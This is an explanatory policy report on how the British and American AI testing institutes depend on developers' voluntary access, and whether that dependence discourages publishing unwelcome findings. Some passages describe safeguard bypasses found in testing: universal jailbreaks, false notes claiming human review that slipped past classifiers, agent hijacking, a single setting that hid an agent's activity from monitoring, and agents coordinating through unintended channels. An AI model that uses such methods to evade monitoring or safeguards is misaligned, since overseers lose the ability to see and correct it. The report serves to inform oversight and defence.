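# Voluntary access to AI models and the publication of findings developers do not want

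## The institutes, their access to AI models, and the findings at issue

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models and advises officials on the risks. The British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that the Trump administration renamed CAISSI in 2026. Both regularly test models before public release, but only the developer can grant this pre-deployment access. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and some of their competitors grant it voluntarily. Neither institute can force them to, so both rely on the goodwill of companies whose products they may have to criticise.

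### Origins and mandates

The British government launched AISI in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, building on an earlier Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justified the institute on the grounds that companies were doing most of the testing of advanced AI themselves, with no common standard and no way for outsiders to verify the results. It also said that tests bearing on national security require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. AISI would therefore run its own tests, do safety research and pass information between companies, government and the public.

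AISI's early list of things to test was broad, including manipulation and persuasion, effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, and "loss of control", meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators or adapting to people's attempts to intervene. AISI had few powers. Ministers wrote that it "is not a regulator", would never certify a system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

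On 14 February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, the department then in charge said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. AISI has since moved into the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It has continued to work on persuasion, and its blog has a "Human Influence" category with posts from 2025 and 2026 on how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and why they flatter users.

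President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into CAISI. NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI.

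CAISI's mandate is narrower than AISI's original one. NIST directs the renamed center to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page mentions influence over people only as "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems. Studying whether an American company's chatbot shifts American users' political views would fall outside the tasks NIST lists for CAISI, whatever access the company gave.

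CAISI is also the weaker of the two institutions. Garance Burke reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, that it had no permanent director, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told Burke that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The previous month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some critics fear that findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Developers may not be responsible when CAISI stays silent, because it also answers to politicians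 who have their own reasons to keep the industry happy.

### What the institutes lack

Many regulators have a statutory information power, which is a legal right to demand documents, data, tests or answers, with penalties for refusal. For example, a law might let a regulator require a chatbot company to hand over, within 28 days, every internal test of whether the chatbot changes its users' opinions. If the company sent nothing, the regulator could fine it for each day of delay. The company could dispute the scope of the demand, but it could not simply refuse. If AISI asked for the same tests, the company could refuse without legal penalty.

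In Britain, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, notes that the government had introduced no such legislation by October 2026. Ministers had taken powers to make some AI safety rules, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out a law.

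*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's framework. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but said cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and the company disagree about a model's safety.

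### The access agreements

Just before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to give AISI pre-release access to their latest models, according to *Safety first?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. On 2 November 2023, the summit's second day, the four companies met with ten governments, the European Union and other companies, including Amazon Web Services, Meta, Mistral AI, Inflection AI and xAI.

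The UK government, as chair, published the outcome in *Safety Testing* (2023), which is mildly worded. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, acknowledged that testing should happen both before and after release, and closed with a "shared ambition" to work together. No company committed in it to supplying a particular model by a particular date, and the text sets no consequence for not taking part. Three months later the AI Safety Institute wrote that companies at Bletchley had "agreed that governments should test their models before they are released", which is firmer than the statement they had endorsed.

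Access was uneven at first. AISI said in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had started. Before that summer's general election, however, Computer Weekly reported that another Commons committee was concerned by press accounts that some developers had not given AISI access. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) found that by June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through. OpenAI had shared models after their launch, but Haven could not establish whether it had also done so beforehand. Haven also quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

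On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. Under each, the US institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research with the company, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with AISI. Haven pointed out that the full text was not public and that the announcement mentioned neither enforcement nor any consequence for a company that disregarded the results. The agreements did lead to tests, with the British and American institutes jointly examining an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December.

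On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the new agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The OpenAI and Anthropic agreements were still in force, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the parties had renegotiated them to match Lutnick's directives and the president's AI action plan. The terms of access can therefore change with the government as well as with a company's wishes.

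AISI also made its own arrangements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft announced on the same day in May as CAISI's. In July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to the recent core models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The minister did not name Meta or xAI, both of which had been at Bletchley.

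Access to AI models is still voluntary, even after AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into companies' computers in the summer of 2026. Weeks later the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities, which is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

### How a pre-deployment test runs

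AISI has described its procedure in more detail than CAISI has, mostly in two accounts from 2024, so some specifics may have changed since. AISI cannot test every model, so it first chooses which to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024), AISI's name at the time, said that it picked models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and partly by how widely people would be able to use them. AISI then needs the developer to agree.

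The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how staff do much of their work before a model arrives, because its launch may be days or weeks away. They write and approve their experiments, a draft of the report and the kind of headline claims they expect to make. Each company and each test has its own code name, and only people on a named list know the details.

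Next comes access itself, and here "access" can mean very different things. At its thinnest it might be the ability to type questions into the finished product. AISI wants a good deal more:

- a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, alongside the version intended for release;
- the ability to switch safety filters off and on, and to give the model further training;
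- regular conversations with the developer's engineers, and the results of the developer's own tests;
- assurances that protect the tests themselves, such as a promise not to log the questions AISI puts to the model.

The developer decides on all of these.

The testing proceeds in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing by hand and devising new ways to attack the safeguards. A serious jump in ability calls for several weeks of expert work, which can include studies of how people perform with and without the model's help. AISI called this scheme its "ideal end state". Its weakness is that the company sets the launch date, which can limit the time for testing. To address this, AISI was considering doing most of the testing on an earlier, similar model.

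AISI then reports privately to the developer, ideally before launch. The developer decides whether to strengthen its safeguards, delay the release, or carry on as planned. AISI does not guarantee that its feedback is accurate. Afterwards, it sometimes publishes a report. AISI said in 2024 that it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It may also leave out other information, depending partly on what each developer has agreed to.

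CAISI's tests follow a similar pattern but involve more of the government. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and a task force of national security specialists regularly gives feedback.

### Influence, oversight and unwelcome findings

Human influence is the ability of people to shape their own decisions and the institutions they live under. AISI's blog also has a category called "Human influence", which covers how AI affects people. Human oversight is the ability of people to see what an AI system does, correct it and stop it. One can exist without the other. For example, engineers might watch a chatbot's every reply and be able to switch it off at any moment while its users' opinions drift steadily in one direction.

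Losses of oversight have already happened on a small scale. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about incidents in which agents acted in ways their operators had not anticipated. In one, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. The minister stressed that all the incidents arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately lowered, and that existing security practice and full monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

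Suppose an institute tests a large developer's new model and makes three discoveries. People who discuss the news with the chatbot for a month move measurably towards one side of a political dispute, and most of them do not notice. Users have begun letting the chatbot make decisions about jobs, money and relationships, and many later regret its choices. The developer's agents, working on the company's own software, act in ways its staff cannot follow, so the staff approve changes they do not understand.

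All three are hypothetical examples of unwelcome findings, meaning results that a company would rather not see published under its name. Many test results are not unwelcome. When AISI called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, the judgement carried a warning, but a company selling a capable product could accept it. A developer can fix a hole in a safeguard before launch, but users' reliance on a chatbot is harder to fix because the habit that worries the tester may also keep customers paying.

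The question is whether an institute that needs a developer's permission becomes less likely to report such findings. It might never run the study, or run it and not publish the results. It might also publish in softer language or leave out the company's name. Several of these choices leave no public trace, so the question is hard to settle by looking at what the institutes have published.

There are three main positions on voluntary access. The first is that depending on it discourages institutes from publishing unwelcome reports, because an institute that embarrasses a developer risks losing access to the next model. The second is that voluntary cooperation reveals more than compulsion, because developers will show a trusted tester things that a regulator would not know to ask for in a legal demand. The third is that a separate body should have legal powers while the institutes keep testing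 by agreement.

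## The case that dependence on access discourages unwelcome reports

A developer that gives an institute access to one model can refuse access to the next, and the institute knows this. Critics of voluntary access argue that this knowledge can deter the institute from reporting unwelcome findings, even if the developer never makes a threat.

### Who makes the argument

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make this case most directly in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI companies. The paper has nearly 50 authors, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need developers' cooperation to see future models, and so may feel "implicit pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize continued access". Reports of safety problems can also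 bring bad press, which gives developers a reason to hide information and evaluators a reason to soften their conclusions. Auditors in other industries face similar pressure, but mandatory audits, standard contract terms and regulators partly protect them.

This is informed opinion, since the passage gives no example of an evaluator that lost access after a critical report, and the authors acknowledge relying on their own experience where published sources are lacking. They also discuss private evaluators and government institutes together, although AISI, unlike a small non-profit, has public money and ministers behind it.

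Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six arrangements for governing AI, including AISI, against six standards from political theory. AISI got the lowest rating, "failing", for its ability to correct or stop the systems it examines, because developers' cooperation "is entirely at the labs' discretion and can be withdrawn at any time". When a developer refuses access, no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public. Rost does not conclude that AISI holds back reports, and rated it "adequate" on accountability, partly because it publishes evaluations and its testing software. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one person's judgement.

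The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote in May 2024 that the voluntary agreements were "fraying". It cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had requested. Many evaluators had told its researchers that current practices were "better suited to the interests of companies than publics or regulators". It wanted Parliament to give AISI powers to compel access and block unsafe releases. It objected that developers shape the tests, but did not accuse AISI of suppressing results.

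Of the three, then, only Brundage and colleagues claim that dependence discourages unwelcome findings. Rost and the Ada Lovelace Institute describe the dependence itself.

### Five routes to silence

Fear of losing access is the most obvious way that dependence could discourage unwelcome reports. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies give access to private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, writes in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that insiders admitted they could not criticise AI companies in public without losing access to their models. This is weak evidence, because the insiders are anonymous and the adviser wants funders to move money from evaluation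 to campaigning. The risk is better established for people who test models without an invitation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier research, that they may lose access or face legal threats.

A developer can reduce access without ending it. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection that limits how many questions they can send. Chan attributed these problems to voluntary access. A developer annoyed with an institute could deliver the next model a week late and blame the launch schedule.

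Publication review is a developer's right to read, redact or approve a report before it appears, and it can stop an institute from publishing findings it wants to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence a month earlier. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an institute might find that a chatbot shifts users' political views because the company trained it to prolong conversations. If the company redacts the training method as a trade secret, readers learn that the chatbot shifts opinions,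 but not why or that the company could have avoided it.

Developers can also influence the choice of topics. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the assessing, who pays and what the public sees. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share private information with outside testers, the tests mostly concern biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and deception by models. Effects on users' opinions or habits are not on that list. Developers may also decide whether a review happens. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that companies may be more willing to commission a one-off review when they expect a favourable result.

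Developers' own publications show a similar gap. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that companies report little in areas where bad results could damage their reputation or attract regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute had earlier found that companies prioritize testing for safety problems that threaten their reputation, but a company can test thoroughly for such problems and still publish little about them.

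Developers' influence over topics is hard to separate from politicians' influence. Rost notes that ministers dropped bias and discrimination from AISI's scope when they changed its name. MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025) summarises a later Ada Lovelace Institute paper, which would judge any new law partly by who decides what "safe AI" means. Despite its narrower scope, the AI Security Institute released RealityTest in June 2026 to measure, in five languages and in text and speech, whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. AISI has therefore not abandoned human influence as a subject, whatever pressure it is under.

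An institute can also publish a finding in wording that does the company little harm. "Most people who discussed the news with this company's chatbot moved towards one party" might become "some systems showed evidence of influence on users' views". Both may be true, but only the first identifies the company, so that customers can switch products or journalists can question it. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators may soften their wording because they depend on the developer for future work or fear legal action. Institutes may also leave out names for good reasons, such as describing a trend across the industry or having tested the products too differently to rank them fairly. Someone who reads only the final text usually cannot tell which reason applied.

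Social ties between evaluators and developers' staff take longer to influence reports. The AI Security Institute advertises that its technical staff include people from leading industry labs, and that it has "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development. Charnock and colleagues think long contact could make evaluators less independent. They suggest rotating staff, having colleagues who work elsewhere check the findings, and requiring a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company they assessed. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors have similar rules.

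The LessWrong post lists career moves between evaluators and AI companies as evidence that they belong to one social group. Several commenters objected. One pointed out that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee, because few other people understand it, and that critics should look for specific bad decisions. That seems partly fair, but a tester who avoids an awkward question out of friendliness makes no decision that a critic could point to. A legal right to information would do little about the influence of these ties, because an inspector with full legal powers may still hope for a job at the company.

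### A simple model of the decision to publish

A short calculation helps show when fear of losing access would lead someone to withhold a report. The model is not from the works above, and its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose an institute has an unwelcome finding about a developer. Let b be the value of publishing it, as the institute sees it. Let q be the chance that the developer responds by cutting off access, and V the value of all the future access the institute would then lose. The institute publishes if

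b > q × V.

To find V, let v be the value of access to one model release, and d the weight, between 0 and 1, that the institute gives to the next release compared with the present one. Losing the next release costs dv, losing the one after that costs d²v, and so on. The whole series adds up to

V = dv / (1 − d).

Suppose access is worth v = 1 to a researcher in each period, and the researcher's discount factor is d = 0.8. The value of future access, V, is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If the chance of losing that access after publishing is q = 0.3, the expected loss from publishing is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. The researcher therefore won't publish a finding worth 1, even though the developer would probably not have retaliated.

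Now suppose a law lets the government demand most of what the developer used to give voluntarily, replacing 90% of any lost access. The amount at stake falls from 4 to 0.4, and the expected loss falls to 0.12. The institute now publishes the same finding. In this model the legal power has its effect without anyone using it, because the institute would lose less if the developer refused access.

| Situation | Access at stake | Expected loss | Publishes a finding worth 1? |
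|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access (v = 1, d = 0.8, q = 0.3) | 4 | 1.2 | No |
| A legal power replaces 90% of lost access | 0.4 | 0.12 | Yes |
| The developer is less likely to retaliate (q = 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| The institute has deeper access (v = 2) | 8 | 2.4 | No |
| The institute gives the future less weight (d = 0.5) | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |

The last two rows are less obvious. Deeper access makes the institute more cautious because it has more to lose, and so does planning for the long term. A deal that lets an institute examine a company's models far more closely could help the institute learn more but reduce what it tells the public.

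The model also applies to milder retaliation. If the developer is 90% likely to respond by withholding a third of the access, the expected loss is 0.9 × 4/3, which is again 1.2.

The example so far assumes that the institute already has its finding, but the institute must first decide whether to run the study, and it can foresee what will happen to the results. Suppose the study takes resources worth 0.3 and has an even chance of producing the unwelcome finding, and a reassuring result is worth 0.2. With the legal power in place, the unwelcome finding is worth 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 after the expected loss. The study is then worth 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.54 on average, so the institute runs it. Without the power, the institute would shelve the unwelcome finding and get nothing for it. The study would then be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, less than the 0.3 it takes, so the institute would do something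 else.

Deciding not to run a study, unlike shelving a finished report, leaves nothing that a parliamentary committee could ask for or a former employee could describe. The institute's staff may not feel any pressure. A team choosing between a study of hacking, which it knows it can publish, and a study of political persuasion, which might cause months of argument with a developer, can choose hacking simply because it wants its work to be read. After a few years the institute will have hired mostly hacking specialists, and the choice will look like a matter of expertise.

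Even an unpublished finding usually has some value, because the institute's private feedback may lead the developer to act. A study of safeguards can therefore be worth running without a published report. Dependence on access should most discourage studies of problems that the developer does not want to fix, such as users' profitable reliance on its chatbot.

### What developers lose by withdrawing

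The main objection to this argument is that developers may be very unlikely to withdraw access over an unwelcome report. They benefit from testing, and a company that stops cooperating with a government institute suffers for it.

Some of the benefits to developers are technical. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes October 2025 reports by Anthropic and OpenAI that they had worked with AISI and CAISI to strengthen their safeguards. A developer that cut ties would lose free expert help and access to the government's knowledge of threats.

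A developer that wants to be believed has a reason to tolerate some criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its safety decisions but cannot publish all the relevant information, some of which would help criminals or competitors. Its solution is to show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. This works only if people believe the outsiders would publish bad news, so an evaluator known for holding back criticism would be useless to the company.

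METR's experience supports the objection that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings without losing access. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recount that, because of one flaw, changing a single setting hid an agent's activity from the monitoring. This finding about human oversight appeared in a public report that named Anthropic. Anthropic did not cut off METR's access. In October it began giving a METR team access like that of an employee, and it said METR would publish the results of its risk assessments.

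OpenAI also became more open after criticism. Two groups, METR and Redwood Research, visited the company in the summer of 2026 to investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had planned to stay two days, but after they identified gaps in what they had been able to examine in early drafts of their report, OpenAI let them come back twice, and they spent six days there in all.

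If q were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the expected loss in the model would be 0.4 and the institute would publish. It would publish a finding worth 1 at any q below 0.25, so the objection holds even if developers sometimes retaliate, provided they do so less than a quarter of the time.

But these cases involve a particular kind of finding. Anthropic had let METR look for holes in its monitoring, and the company could close each hole METR found. Nobody had asked METR whether Claude makes its users more dependent or changes how they vote. A developer might welcome the first sort of report and resent the second, so q probably varies with the subject. A few good experiences with security findings would then be weak evidence of how developers treat findings on human influence.

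Withdrawing access may also harm developers less than the objection assumes. No law penalised developers that held back models from AISI in 2024, although two had followed through by June, which suggests that bad publicity has some effect. But a refusal can attract bad publicity only if someone finds out about it, and nobody has to disclose one. Companies can also reduce access without ending it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

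Developers can also turn to other outside evaluators. A company that fell out with AISI could still tell customers that independent experts examine its models. It could replace the institute's opinion on how chatbots affect their users, but it could not easily replace the classified knowledge that a government brings to tests for weapons risks. The institute's bargaining position is therefore weakest on chatbots' effects on users, where a company may be most sensitive.

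### Capture, and evaluators who need their clients

Economists and political scientists call it regulatory capture when overseers end up serving the companies they oversee. George Stigler's classic 1971 account concerned established companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. Later writers extended the idea to rules that are too weak.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and was caused by industry influence on policymakers. They interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, mainly about the United States. In 15 sessions, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer officials towards some problems and away from others, as an important channel of influence. In seven, they mentioned the status of industry figures, whose technical reputation makes officials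 defer to them. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence.

Agenda-setting corresponds closely to the choice of topics, and status to social ties, but fear of losing access fits less well. Wei and colleagues list private threats among the possible channels but set them aside as less relevant to the United States. In the case described here, a company does not need to threaten anyone, because the institute can work out the consequences for itself. This makes the argument harder to prove than an ordinary accusation of capture, since there may be no meeting, message or payment to uncover. It also means that a developer acting in good faith could still discourage unwelcome reports.

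Auditors and certifiers paid by their clients are a closer comparison. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, they may, consciously or not, favour results that please the client. They say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Experiments on auditors can measure that bias more directly than interviews about AI can. AI developers see the problem too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic was paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though the company said pooled or government funding would be better.

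Governments fund AISI and CAISI, so the institutes avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. But they depend on developers for access, which is harder to replace than money. A government can fund auditors through a levy on the industry, but a levy cannot buy an unreleased model that its owner does not want to share. AISI does have some protection, because a developer that wants the British government's judgement cannot go elsewhere for it, whereas a company can replace its auditor with a more accommodating one. How strong that protection is depends on whether developers feel they need a government's judgement at all.

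### What the argument predicts

If dependence on access deters the institutes, we should expect them to publish fewer adverse reports that name a cooperating developer than they would if the law guaranteed access. They could still publish high scores for a named model's hacking skills, which a company can tolerate, or adverse findings about unnamed products. They could also criticise a developer that has never given them access, because it has none to withdraw.

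If dependence on access discourages unwelcome reports, reports on cooperating developers should cover weaknesses the company can fix more often than revenue-generating effects on users. Adverse findings should also tend to come out late, after the company has replaced the model and the embarrassment has faded.

Counting reports will not show whether dependence on access discourages unwelcome ones, because other explanations predict some of the same gaps. Companies that cooperate may make safer products, and officials may withhold results for security reasons. The institutes' publication record can still help distinguish these explanations, if one looks at where the gaps occur.

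Publication review should mainly affect work that relies on private access from a developer, leaving an institute free to report what it learns from public products. Fear of losing access should affect both kinds of work, since a company can punish a study of its public chatbot by withholding its next model. Political pressure to protect American industry should also discourage criticism of American companies that have never given the institute access, whereas an institute worried only about access would still criticise them.

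## The case that voluntary cooperation reveals more than compulsion

An institute cannot report a problem it never sees, and much of what it needs is inside the companies: unreleased models, half-finished safeguards, and the knowledge of the engineers who built them. Defenders of the voluntary system think a developer that wants to help will show a tester far more than a law could force it to show. If they are right, the knowledge institutes gain is worth more than the freedom to publish that they give up.

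British ministers have repeatedly defended the system in these terms. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in March, Narayan (2026) said that "close collaboration with industry" lets information flow, and that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many vulnerabilities before release. When an MP asked the previous October what mandatory testing would do for public safety, Narayan offered no assessment and instead described the voluntary work, which by then covered more than 30 models.

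### The joint security work of 2025

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. These accounts are the most detailed evidence for the voluntary approach.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May of that year. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual guardrails, and its internal policy on biological misuse. It also let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. Its engineers built special configurations in response to AISI's early results. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

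CAISI staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The flaws could let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the staff thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

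Anthropic let both institutes test its "constitutional classifiers", filters that detect attempts to get dangerous material out of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, details of the weaknesses it already knew about, and the classifiers' live scores. The teams were in contact every day at critical points.

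| System | What the testers found | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Two flaws that allowed a takeover when combined with hijacking | Fixed them within one business day |
| OpenAI's monitoring for biological misuse | Universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that defeat safeguards across many requests | Strengthened the monitoring and measured it against those attacks |
| OpenAI's product settings | Ways to move malicious content in or out without triggering moderation | Changed the configuration |
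| Anthropic's classifiers | False notes claiming that a human had reviewed the content, which bypassed detection | Patched the weakness |
| Anthropic's classifiers | A universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges | Rebuilt the safeguard's architecture |

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI wrote that by the end AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, because a universal attack now required sophisticated methods and triggered so many warnings that the company would probably have banned the attacker first.

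These are the companies' own accounts of faults they had already dealt with, and a company is unlikely to advertise a warning it ignored. But the AI Security Institute confirmed the main point. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credited both companies with the "in-depth model access necessary" for the work, including tools and safeguard details that are not public. Some of the failures would have been much harder to find from outside. Anthropic also rebuilt a safeguard rather than just blocking one attack, which suggests that the testers had found something serious.

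### What a willing developer adds

When developers trust an evaluator, it can get information early enough to be useful. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentary transcript, records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had early access because it was "very well respected by developers". AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. Ministers then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences. That kind of warning helps a hospital or a bank even if nobody publishes the test results.

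Developers can also give evaluators more access as trust grows. Anthropic's work with the institutes started as consultations and grew into access at several stages of development. The company found that sustained work uncovered more complex weaknesses than single tests did.

A legal demand obtains only what its author knew to ask for. A company ordered to hand over its tests of a chatbot's effect on opinions might send two finished reports on the day of the deadline. It might leave out an experiment that staff abandoned when the early numbers looked bad, because its lawyers decide that an unfinished experiment is not a test. An engineer on good terms with the testers might have told them about the experiment in the first week.

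The evidence that AI companies would respond to a legal demand in this way is indirect. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) point out in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. A company could let evaluators type questions into a model, show them nothing else, and claim that it had complied.

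Better drafting could solve much of this. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree on a scale of access, from questions and answers to full inspection of a model's internals. A legal demand could specify a level on that scale. It would be much harder to draft a demand that engineers build new test configurations around AISI's latest results, as OpenAI's did. The case for voluntary cooperation is therefore stronger for effort and candour than for finished models and documents, which a regulator can easily describe.

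Reporting a fault privately gives the developer time to fix it before attackers learn of it. If CAISI had published its attack on ChatGPT Agent on the day it first worked, criminals could have used it until OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. Aviation's voluntary reporting schemes rely on a similar bargain, since people disclose errors more freely when they are not punished for doing so.

But private reporting protects the public only if the developer acts. In the same Lords exchange, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account and replied that regulators in each sector were best placed to handle the risks.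 By then the US government had used its existing powers to make Anthropic withdraw both models.

Developers may also be more open with an adviser than with a regulator that can punish them. Anthropic gave government testers a list of its own known weaknesses. A company that expected fines for such weaknesses would have its lawyers review the list before sharing it, and might stop keeping one. AISI can ask a company's engineers what worries them without their answers becoming evidence against their employer.

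The same friendliness can change how an institute sees its job. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described CAISI's task as working with American developers to "actively protect the private sector from AI security risks". An organisation with that task will readily tell OpenAI that attackers can hijack its agent. It has less reason to tell the public that OpenAI's users have become dependent on its chatbot, because then the private sector is the source of the risk.

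OpenAI has called for federal legislation that would strengthen CAISI and have the federal government lead testing of the most advanced systems. If a leading developer can support such a law, legal backing for testing need not end cooperation, although much would depend on what the law let officials demand and publish.

### Why developers want limits on publication

The RUSI paper sets out the two main reasons developers give for keeping some of what testers learn confidential, which are to protect trade secrets and to withhold details that would help attackers. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI developers. Google, one of the companies that decide how much access evaluators get, helped pay for the analysis, though RUSI states that the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views. The paper also criticises developers for strict limits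 on access that have kept independent researchers from doing meaningful tests.

The paper covers private evaluators rather than government regulators, but AISI holds much of the same material. Someone who learns how a company trained a model or prepared its training data could use that knowledge to build a rival. Test results could show an attacker which defences fail. Sharing a model can also lead to its accidental release. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

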